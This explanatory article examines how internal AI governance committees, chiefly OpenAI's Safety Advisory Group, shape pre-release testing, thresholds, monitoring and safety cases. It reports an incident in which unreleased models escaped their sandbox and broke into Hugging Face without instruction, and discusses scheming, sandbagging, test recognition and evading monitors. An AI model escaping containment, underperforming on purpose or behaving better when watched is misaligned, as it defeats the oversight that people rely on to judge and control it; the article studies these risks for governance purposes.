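# Internal AI governance committees and how they affect the testing of models before release

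## What internal AI governance committees do

An AI governance committee is a standing group inside a company, or on its board of directors, that sets rules for AI models or reviews the models before the company puts them to use. The best-known committees are at laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time). Companies that only buy or adapt a model also have to decide whether it is fit for their purposes, and some advisers urge them to set up their own committees.

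A laboratory's committee normally works from a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to protective measures and release decisions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published such a policy by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set out conditions under which they would hold back a release, and eight set out conditions for halting development, while Cohere set out neither.

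### Three kinds of committee

OpenAI has a board committee and a management group that are easy to confuse because both have "safety" in their names.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. It oversees management and can demand reports from executives and review their decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, quotes a mandate that covers the company's safety practices in developing and deploying models. The group adds that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. Even if it does, outsiders can infer little from this about whether directors would use that power.

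The management group is the Safety Advisory Group, a set of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's main safety framework, the group reviews the test results for each model the framework covers and recommends what to do next. Executives then accept or reject the recommendation. The group is much more closely involved in testing than the directors are, and it can request more tests.

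A company that buys its models needs a different kind of committee, because the risk depends heavily on how the company uses them. IBM Promontory's *AI Governance and Risk Management*, a consultancy guide for banks, recommends an "AI Council" whose members come from compliance, information security, the business divisions and the team that checks the bank's statistical models. The council approves standards, handles problems that staff escalate and settles disputes about how much damage a given use could do. The council reviews uses more than models. A bank might let staff summarise internal documents with a model but hesitate to let the same model help decide who gets a loan. The consultancy sells this design, and its guide doesn't describe how such a council has worked at an actual bank. The design broadly matches advice from NIST, the US standards agency, which tells organisations to cover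 third-party systems in their AI policies and to specify how they test models and how legal and risk staff review them.

### One model's path to release

Pre-deployment testing covers all the tests run on a model before anyone puts it to use. At a laboratory with rules like OpenAI's, this testing starts while a new frontier model is still being trained. The laboratory's own staff run evaluations on saved copies of the model. An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Many are automated, with a program that gives the model a fixed list of questions or tasks and scores the answers.

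Containment is the main protection during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research. A committee may already have grounds to step in at this stage, because OpenAI commits to having adequate protections in place during development for any model that reaches the higher of its two danger levels, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued for a broader requirement. Laboratories would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called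 that standard an aspiration, because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that make them harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out its full ability. A model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has the knowledge, and a model without the right tools may fail a task it could otherwise finish. OpenAI therefore says that it tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It still treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared address elicitation. The omission matters because readers of a report can't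 tell from a low score alone whether the model was weak or the test was half-hearted.

The laboratory then compares the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the company's policy requires stronger protections. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

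No test measures either of those things directly. Staff choose automated evaluations that approximate them and set in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a written report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies, consultations with experts or tests by outsiders. The group uses judgement as well as scores to decide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy on how the company meets its legal duties, reports that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out.

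OpenAI went through this process publicly with a model called Astra. The company first warned that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to apply stronger protections.

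A laboratory's own staff will probably use a model before the public does. This internal deployment is a kind of release, and it carries risks. Thieves can steal the model from company servers, an employee can misuse it, and a model that works as an agent can take actions that nobody wanted. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that laboratories should, at a minimum, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Laboratories also test alignment at this stage, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and staff watch what it does in daily work. A committee can hold the model back here too. OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders see very little of this stage. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*,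 Gomez, Buick and colleagues judged in late 2025 that external checks still largely failed to cover risks from internal use before release.

External deployment, or release, exposes a model to customers and attackers, so testers turn their attention to safeguards. These are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse, monitoring its use, or giving access only to trusted customers. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "frontier mitigations" for much the same thing. During elicitation, testers removed the model's refusals to see what it could do, but now they leave the safeguards on and try to break them. Deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards is called red-teaming, and both people and programs do it. One red-teamer may look for a wording that gets past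 the refusals, while another sees how many accounts they can open before the company notices.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. At OpenAI, a second report describes how severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each route to it, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. This review is the best-known release gate, a point at which a model may not proceed until a named person or body approves. Laboratories continue to evaluate and monitor models after release.

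Company employees run most of the tests before a model's release, and the existence of a testing team can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company disputes this and says the team still exists.

External evaluators, organisations outside the company that test its models or review its safety claims, supply some of the evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four such organisations would become "embedded assessors", two months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders the kind of access employees have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower access. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI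 before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI, which still largely decides what the assessors see, replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Those who build, those who check, those who audit

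Risk managers' standard safeguard against people going easy on their own work is called the "three lines of defence". In the version that the consultancy IBM Promontory recommends to banks, one group builds and operates the AI system, a separate group validates it and challenges the builders, and auditors examine whether the whole arrangement works. IBM Promontory advises that the validation group should keep the final sign-off on validation even when automated tests find no problems.

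The division is harder to maintain at a frontier laboratory. Drawing out a model's full ability takes much the same skill as building it, so the people best able to check a model may be close colleagues of the people who built it. A management committee that reviews the checkers' results counts as a checker in this scheme, but its members may also have a stake in the launch. At OpenAI, for instance, company leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

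Internal auditors are supposed to be more removed from the work they review, and they report directly to the board. Internal audit is common at listed companies and in finance, and Gomez and colleagues describe what it could look like at an AI developer. Auditors could examine the model itself, for example by checking whether evaluations reflect how it behaves, or the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. They could also examine the governance, checking whether the safety committee, the release gate and the rules for overriding them function as described. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it costs the most, goes out of date fastest and is the most likely to delay a launch. Auditing the governance is cheaper and stays current longer. When they wrote, in December 2025, there was little sign that developers had this kind of assurance over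 their governance as a whole.

Even a good auditor depends on what staff have written down. Auditors can easily spot a missing test if the rules required it, but it is much harder for them to spot one that someone considered and decided not to run.

### Three powers

People often say that a committee "approves" a model, and the word covers three separate powers. The first is setting the testing rules, which determine which models need tests, which tests they need, and what score counts as a warning. The second is judging the results, including whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The third is approving release.

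A single body may set the rules for testing, judge the results and approve release, or it may do only one of these. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a large share in setting the rules, because it approves the descriptions of possible harm from which the thresholds are derived. It also judges the results, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, approves release. In IBM Promontory's design for a bank, the board approves the overall framework, the AI Council approves the standards, and independent validators judge the more consequential uses.

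A committee that can veto a release is in a weak position if the development team chooses the tests, because it will see only the evidence that the team decided to collect. A committee that writes demanding rules may find that someone else interprets the results leniently. Testers respond to all three powers, because the rules determine which tests they must run, and the way others judge and act on the results determines how much a worrying result will hurt them and their colleagues.

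A bad result could be a heavy burden on the people who found it, since it may lead to more tests, new safeguards, tighter limits on who can use the model, or a late launch. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since it asks its Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A committee can improve testing by demanding evidence, refusing thin reports and insisting on time to do the work. But if it also makes every alarming result a burden for the people who found it, while skipping a test has no consequences for them, it gives them a reason to test less, push the model less hard or leave things out of the record. A strict committee can therefore raise or lower the amount and quality of testing, depending on what follows from a test.

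## Which models are reviewed, and when

A committee can judge only the models that reach it, so each company needs a trigger, which is a rule for when a model must be reviewed. Some triggers are visible events, such as a planned launch. Others depend on how capable the model is, and these are harder to apply because staff have to guess the model's capabilities before testing has measured them.

### OpenAI's covered deployments

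Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a new or updated deployment needs review if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. There is an exception if an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks at that threshold. The exception saves work, since a monitor built for one model can often protect the next, and OpenAI thought that most deployments might need few new safeguards. The framework gives four examples of what the rule covers:

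- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, such as its o1 and o3 models;
- any agentic system (one that carries out long tasks by itself) that substantially raises the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only staff use;
- a significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update, or a distilled model (one that learns from a stronger model's outputs), whose capability rises unexpectedly.

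A planned launch is easy to identify as a reason for review, but someone still has to decide whether a smaller model counts as a frontier model. Changed conditions matter because the same model can be far more dangerous when different people control it. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can retrain it for a harmful purpose. Because OpenAI was publishing the weights of gpt-oss, it trained the model on biological and cyber tasks to estimate the worst that others could do with it. It did no such training for GPT-5.5, which it offers only through its own platform. OpenAI explained the difference in a survey for *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies on safety.

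The trigger for unexpected gains is circular. OpenAI can discover a jump in ability only by testing the update, but the rule covers an update only once someone has reason to suspect a jump. Running automated tests on every update would solve this, but in the framework OpenAI commits to those tests only for covered models. According to a footnote, if OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, versions it distils or fine-tunes from that model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is sensible most of the time, but if the original finding is wrong, the mistake can carry over to all the models derived from it.

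When staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This takes the decision away from the team that wants to launch, but the group can rule only on cases that somebody brings to it. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework, so an overlooked model may still be reviewed if an employee knows about both the model and the rule.

Whether a model is reviewed also depends on the kind of danger it poses. An unusually persuasive model would not trigger a review on that ground, because OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies in 2025. The company's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with its legal duties, uses different criteria. The laws behind it select models partly by the computing power used to train them, and as part of this framework OpenAI also estimates the risk of losing control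 of a model. One policy may therefore cover a model that the other leaves out.

### Reviewing by the calendar

Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the 186-page August 2026 edition, it disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so a policy that required reviews only before launches would not have covered it.

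A fixed calendar can delay reviews. The August edition covered the period to 15 July. A model that staff began to use on 16 July would have missed it and, at the slower pace, might not appear in a report until February 2027. Regular reports are good for catching models that other triggers have missed, but somebody still has to check a powerful model before people start using it. Most companies with safety frameworks combine the two approaches to some extent. METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the common elements of these policies, which typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

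### Small updates that add up

Laboratories now improve their models in small steps, and a series of minor updates can add up to a major one. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time, each update adds 4 percentage points, and the company requires a review after a jump of 10 points. If staff compare each version with the one before it, five updates will take the model to 40% without a review. If they compare it with the last fully reviewed version, the third update will trigger one. The baseline therefore matters as much as the size of the jump, and OpenAI's example of "unexpectedly significant increases" does not specify the baseline.

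Google DeepMind made what it called very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. It did not mention them in the model card, the public summary of a model and its tests. It explained that it regarded Gemini 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. Elsewhere in the survey, however, it cited the 3.1 Pro model card to describe the tests on its "last release of a new model". The changes may well have been harmless, but if the company uses "new" in two senses, outsiders can't tell which updates will get a full report. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai all said that they had released the same version they tested.

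Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting the model to new products makes it riskier. These reviews should catch changes that build up slowly, although six months is a long time at the current pace of development.

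### Use by staff before the release gate

A review that begins with release misses whatever happens during internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, makes the fullest case for governing internal deployment separately.

The argument is that the most advanced systems exist inside a laboratory before they exist anywhere else, so any new danger appears there first. The laboratory also has a strong reason to use them immediately. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable labour, and a model that can do part of their job helps the company build the next model sooner. The leading company could extend its lead this way. It might then release less to the public, and some models could be used only inside the company and never undergo a pre-release review.

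Internal models may also have fewer safeguards than the public versions and more access to the company's systems. Stix and colleagues focus on two possible results. In one, a company gives research work to a model that is scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and the model gains access to more and more resources undetected. In the other, AI research accelerates so much in private that a company gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions.

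Stix and colleagues had little evidence about what laboratories did, and they acknowledged that nothing public showed whether internal models received less scrutiny. One part of their argument has since gained support, because a leading laboratory now has a very capable model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. This is weaker evidence for the part about motives, since a company might keep a model in-house for safety or cost as easily as for advantage over its rivals.

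By this argument, OpenAI's 2025 framework had uneven coverage. For a model at the High level in biology, the specific safeguards against misuse applied before external release. For High cyber ability, OpenAI also required safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment. For High ability in AI research, the specific guidelines called only for security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. This was the lightest requirement of the three, which is surprising because a model that speeds up AI research does most of that work inside the company. The Critical level required safeguards during development in every category, but OpenAI placed no model at that level until it designated Astra, more than sixteen months after publishing the framework.

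Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test for scheming before staff get access. Apollo runs such tests, so it has some interest in the recommendation. They also recommend that companies give staff different levels of access according to need, set up a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment, and share a report on each system with selected staff and government agencies before its internal use begins. Existing law may already cover internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

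Staff learn a great deal about a model by working with it, so a company that keeps everyone out until the tests are complete may lose useful evidence. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes "development access", for specific teams that are testing or improving a model, from "broad deployment", when many teams have it for normal use. A review between those two steps would preserve most of the early evidence while limiting how many people and systems an untested model can affect.

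### What companies say about testing before staff use

The Future of Life Institute has asked the companies this question in several surveys. In the summer of 2025, xAI told the institute that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, although it kept records of internal use for at least 30 days. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, reported formal requirements that were less strict than those for release. OpenAI cited the safeguards it would require during development for Critical models and said it had no such models. It did not mention its rule about High cyber ability and large-scale internal deployment, perhaps because it did not yet think the rule applied to any model.

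In a second round later that year, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had finished their work only after broad internal deployment. One other company had completed its external tests before such deployment, and another had completed them for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). OpenAI gave the same answer in 2026, and the institute urged it to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad staff use.

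The question was about external tests, so OpenAI may have done plenty of its own testing before most staff got access. The companies were also describing their own conduct, and only five returned the 2026 survey. Even so, OpenAI repeatedly gave the same unflattering answer, and a company has little reason to do that unless the answer is true.

OpenAI changed its account of its requirements in 2026, when it told the Future of Life Institute that High cyber ability made internal deployment a risk in itself, because a model with that ability might succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI was speeding up its work on evaluations and safeguards for internal use, and an automated monitor was already reviewing the activity of its standard internal coding agents. Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of models. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists automatic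 monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, and of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The Claude Code monitoring is "offline", meaning that it examines the model's actions afterward.

A company that thinks only in terms of customers and employees can easily leave contractors outside its protections, because they are neither the public nor quite staff. In May 2025 Anthropic began to deploy models with filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that those filters did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models until April 2026, eleven months later, and that there were 133 million such conversations.

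### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI's short account, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes several models rather than one. According to that account, staff were running internal evaluations of cyberattack ability and had reduced the safeguards to see everything the models could do. The models got past the controls that isolated them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

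Monitoring was off at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The problem was what the review rules covered. A release gate could not have helped, because nobody was proposing to release the model. OpenAI's rule about large-scale internal deployment does not clearly apply either, since an evaluation is much smaller. Monitoring might have helped, but OpenAI had left it off because of an estimate that turned out to be too low. The evaluations that were still under way could have corrected that estimate.

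The incident also shows that thorough elicitation carries a risk, because a dangerous model may be least restrained during the tests that matter most to a committee. Companies need to protect the test itself rather than test less thoroughly, since OpenAI would not have learned what the model could do from a weak test.

Constantin reports that OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, a predecessor of Astra, and, since 7 August, whenever Astra uses tools. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required.

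It is probably easier to tell whether a new model is as capable as Sol than to predict whether it could carry out a severe attack, so this rule should miss fewer models. But the rule still depends on someone's estimate. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but OpenAI had not seen the risk before the breach. The cost of monitoring also gives staff a reason to place a borderline model just below the threshold.

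OpenAI could instead have required committee approval before every dangerous test, and a reviewer might then have asked whether monitoring was on. But a team that has to wait for approval may postpone the test or choose a milder one. Automatic monitoring uses more computing power but doesn't require testers to ask permission, so it is the better choice if the aim is to safeguard tests and still run plenty of them.

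### A review at each stage

By October 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's main AI testing body, also thought that review started too late. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks were now emerging during development.

The following month, OpenAI described a new arrangement that requires one review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training runs now have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

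Reviews before broad internal use require less guesswork than reviews triggered by a model's abilities, because staff can tell when a model is about to move from a research team to the rest of the company without knowing how dangerous it is. Even a model that everyone believes to be weak would still get a review before that move. However, the Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so in such a case containment and monitoring during the research stage matter more than the review at the end of it.

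Review could also come too late if a company keeps calling a model a research model while more and more teams use it for ordinary work. Auditors could check for this by comparing access records with the Future of Life Institute's definition of broad deployment.

Reviews between stages do little to address small updates, because a model can improve many times while it remains in staff use. A reinforcement learning run can make a model substantially more capable without moving it to a new stage. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would help by requiring staff to reconsider the risks before such gains accumulate.

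## The test evidence a committee sees

Committee members mostly read about tests instead of running them, so they depend on what staff write down. At OpenAI, staff prepare two reports for the Safety Advisory Group. The Capabilities Report covers what a model can do, and the Safeguards Report covers how well the company's protections would limit harm. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out both, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to eWeek, the company was rewriting its safety rules by August, so some details may change.

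### The Capabilities Report

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations" because they suit a fast pace of releases. The biology tests cover sensitive information about five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. They also measure whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online.

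OpenAI calls the warning score for each test its "indicative threshold". Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for staff to decide after an alarming result that it was too low. The scores go into the Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the group interprets them. If the model's tools crashed in half the runs, for example, a low score would mean much less.

The Safety Advisory Group can then rule on whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It can clear a model without further study if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds.

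A deep dive is slower than the automated tests and relies much more on people. It is meant to check whether the automated scores mean what they appear to mean. An automated test can show that a model correctly answers a question about growing a microbe, but it takes a laboratory study to find out whether a beginner could grow one with the model's help.

Under these rules, a high score leads to safeguards or further study, while a low score can end the inquiry. Mistakes that make a model look weaker than it is are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which should catch some of these mistakes. But the group also has discretion over when to order a deep dive, and it has little reason to order one when scores are misleadingly low.

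### What a low score can rule out

A single success in a fair test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure rules out the danger only if the testers made a thorough effort at elicitation. Even a thorough effort goes out of date, because methods of elicitation and scaffolding keep improving. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework gives this as the reason for treating a single result as a lower bound on ability. A few months after release, someone may build better software around the same model and get it to finish tasks it failed during testing. Users also vastly outnumber testers. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version of the policy, argues that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything that internet users will. It recommends assuming that others can go further than the testers did, and setting thresholds accordingly.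 OpenAI says it applies "appropriate safety margins", which leaves their size to the reviewers' judgement.

High scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score on them doesn't necessarily mean a model has reached the threshold. One reason is that a test may cover only part of a dangerous task. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a beginner through making a weapon, but one that answers them well may still fail at later steps. Tests like these are most useful for ruling out a dangerous ability, and poor elicitation makes them less reliable for that purpose.

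A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists this as a subject for research. Testers are supposed to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. The 2026 document has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, and a model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. A committee would have reason to doubt such a model's low scores in biology and cyberattacks too, so it would make sense to settle first whether the model can evade detection.

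### Rare failures

Some dangers depend on how often a model misbehaves. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, 10 million such requests from users would lead to about 30,000 failures.

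The true number may be zero, but 1,000 trials can't show that. To get the limit down to one in 10 million, the testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure. A low failure rate also protects less than it seems to, because attackers can keep trying. At 0.3% per attempt, about 230 attempts would give an even chance of success.

A committee that reads "no failures found" therefore needs to know how many trials were run and where the prompts came from, since the calculation assumes that the prompts resemble real use. Testers often choose unusually difficult prompts, which can make the test harsher than real use, but they can't include problems they haven't thought of.

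OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by simulating a release. Staff take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's reply, and have the new model answer instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models. Before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, researchers recorded predictions of how often it would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across all the releases they studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15, though the largest errors were far bigger. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially after release, the simulation was considerably more accurate than the difficult prompts OpenAI was using for launch decisions.

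Realistic conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that models can generally recognise ordinary evaluations. GPT-5.2 classified almost all the examples in some traditional coding benchmarks as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, traditional evaluations will make it look safer than it is.

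The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 10 million messages would contain 50 cases. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million. A committee still needs red-teamers to search for rare but catastrophic failures.

### The Safeguards Report

Once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, staff start work on its safeguards and decide how to measure each one and how well it must perform. For malicious users, OpenAI allows staff to argue, for example, that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to get round the refusals, that monitors would catch attackers before they did too much harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Each argument needs its own evidence. A test of how often red-teamers defeat the refusals doesn't measure how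 quickly the monitors respond.

The model might also cause harm by itself. Staff may argue that it behaves well, that oversight would stop it, that it has no access to the systems it would need, or that it isn't able to act alone. The last argument relies on low scores, as does a reassuring Capabilities Report, so one round of poor elicitation could make a model look weak in the Capabilities Report and safe in the second document.

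Staff also note any important limits of their evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The standard is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and there is no formula for deciding this from the evidence. In its 2026 document, OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that conclusion, so later reviewers can check its reasoning.

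### Safety cases

A committee may receive two reports full of test results and still have to work out what the results show together. In a safety case, the writers state a conclusion, break it into the claims it depends on, and attach evidence to each claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to a given context, so a case for letting 50 researchers use a model would not justify giving it to the public.

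Suppose staff claim that a model can't escape from its sandbox unnoticed. They need evidence that the sandbox is secure and that the monitors would detect an escape. If nobody has tested the monitors, a reviewer reading the safety case can see that the claim about them has no support. The missing test would be much less noticeable in a table of results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and that they consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation.

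OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply the idea to training runs, before anyone proposes a release. The journalist 卜 describes them for a Chinese financial news site in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"). The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, staff review the training data, repair exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. For containment, they secure the sandbox in several layers and keep red-teaming it. For monitoring, they set deadlines for responding to priority alerts, and a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its models do during training, evaluation and internal use, so that investigators can check the original evidence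 instead of relying on a summary.

When the case is ready, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report on both. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

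People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The dissent report addresses this weakness of safety cases, but how well it works will probably depend on who writes it. A close colleague of the training team may hold back, and someone far from the team may not understand the training run well enough to find the serious flaws. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally when 卜 described them.

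### Who writes the evidence

Even honest staff have to leave things out of a report, because an evaluation may produce thousands of transcripts. Somebody decides which ones to describe and whether an odd result was a warning or a software fault. The Safety Advisory Group can seek an independent expert's opinion of the evidence, but it doesn't have to. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which lets the people who ran the tests notice if something important was left out.

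In 2026 it became unclear who at OpenAI was compiling the evidence on catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company broke up its preparedness team, which had compiled this evidence and designed ways to contain the risks. In an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by 18 August.

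According to The Next Web, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the preparedness team for about five months, has moved to work on self-improving AI. A committee needs to know whether anyone still compares the evidence across areas, because a specialist in one area could miss a risk that comes from a combination of capabilities. OpenAI's framework warns, for example, that a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

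Specialists who sit with the engineers may hear about problems sooner than a central team would, but they are also closer to the people who want to launch. OpenAI slowed down its next model in early August because of the model's cyber abilities, so alarming evidence could still reach decision-makers.

Some warnings never appear in a formal report, so a committee can't weigh them unless someone passes them on. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not doing enough to secure its models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could launch on time.

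People who write the evidence also need to feel able to include bad news. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and other oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are hardly neutral about their dismissals, and they were describing the mood at a company they had left. But two of them had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, so they knew the work well.

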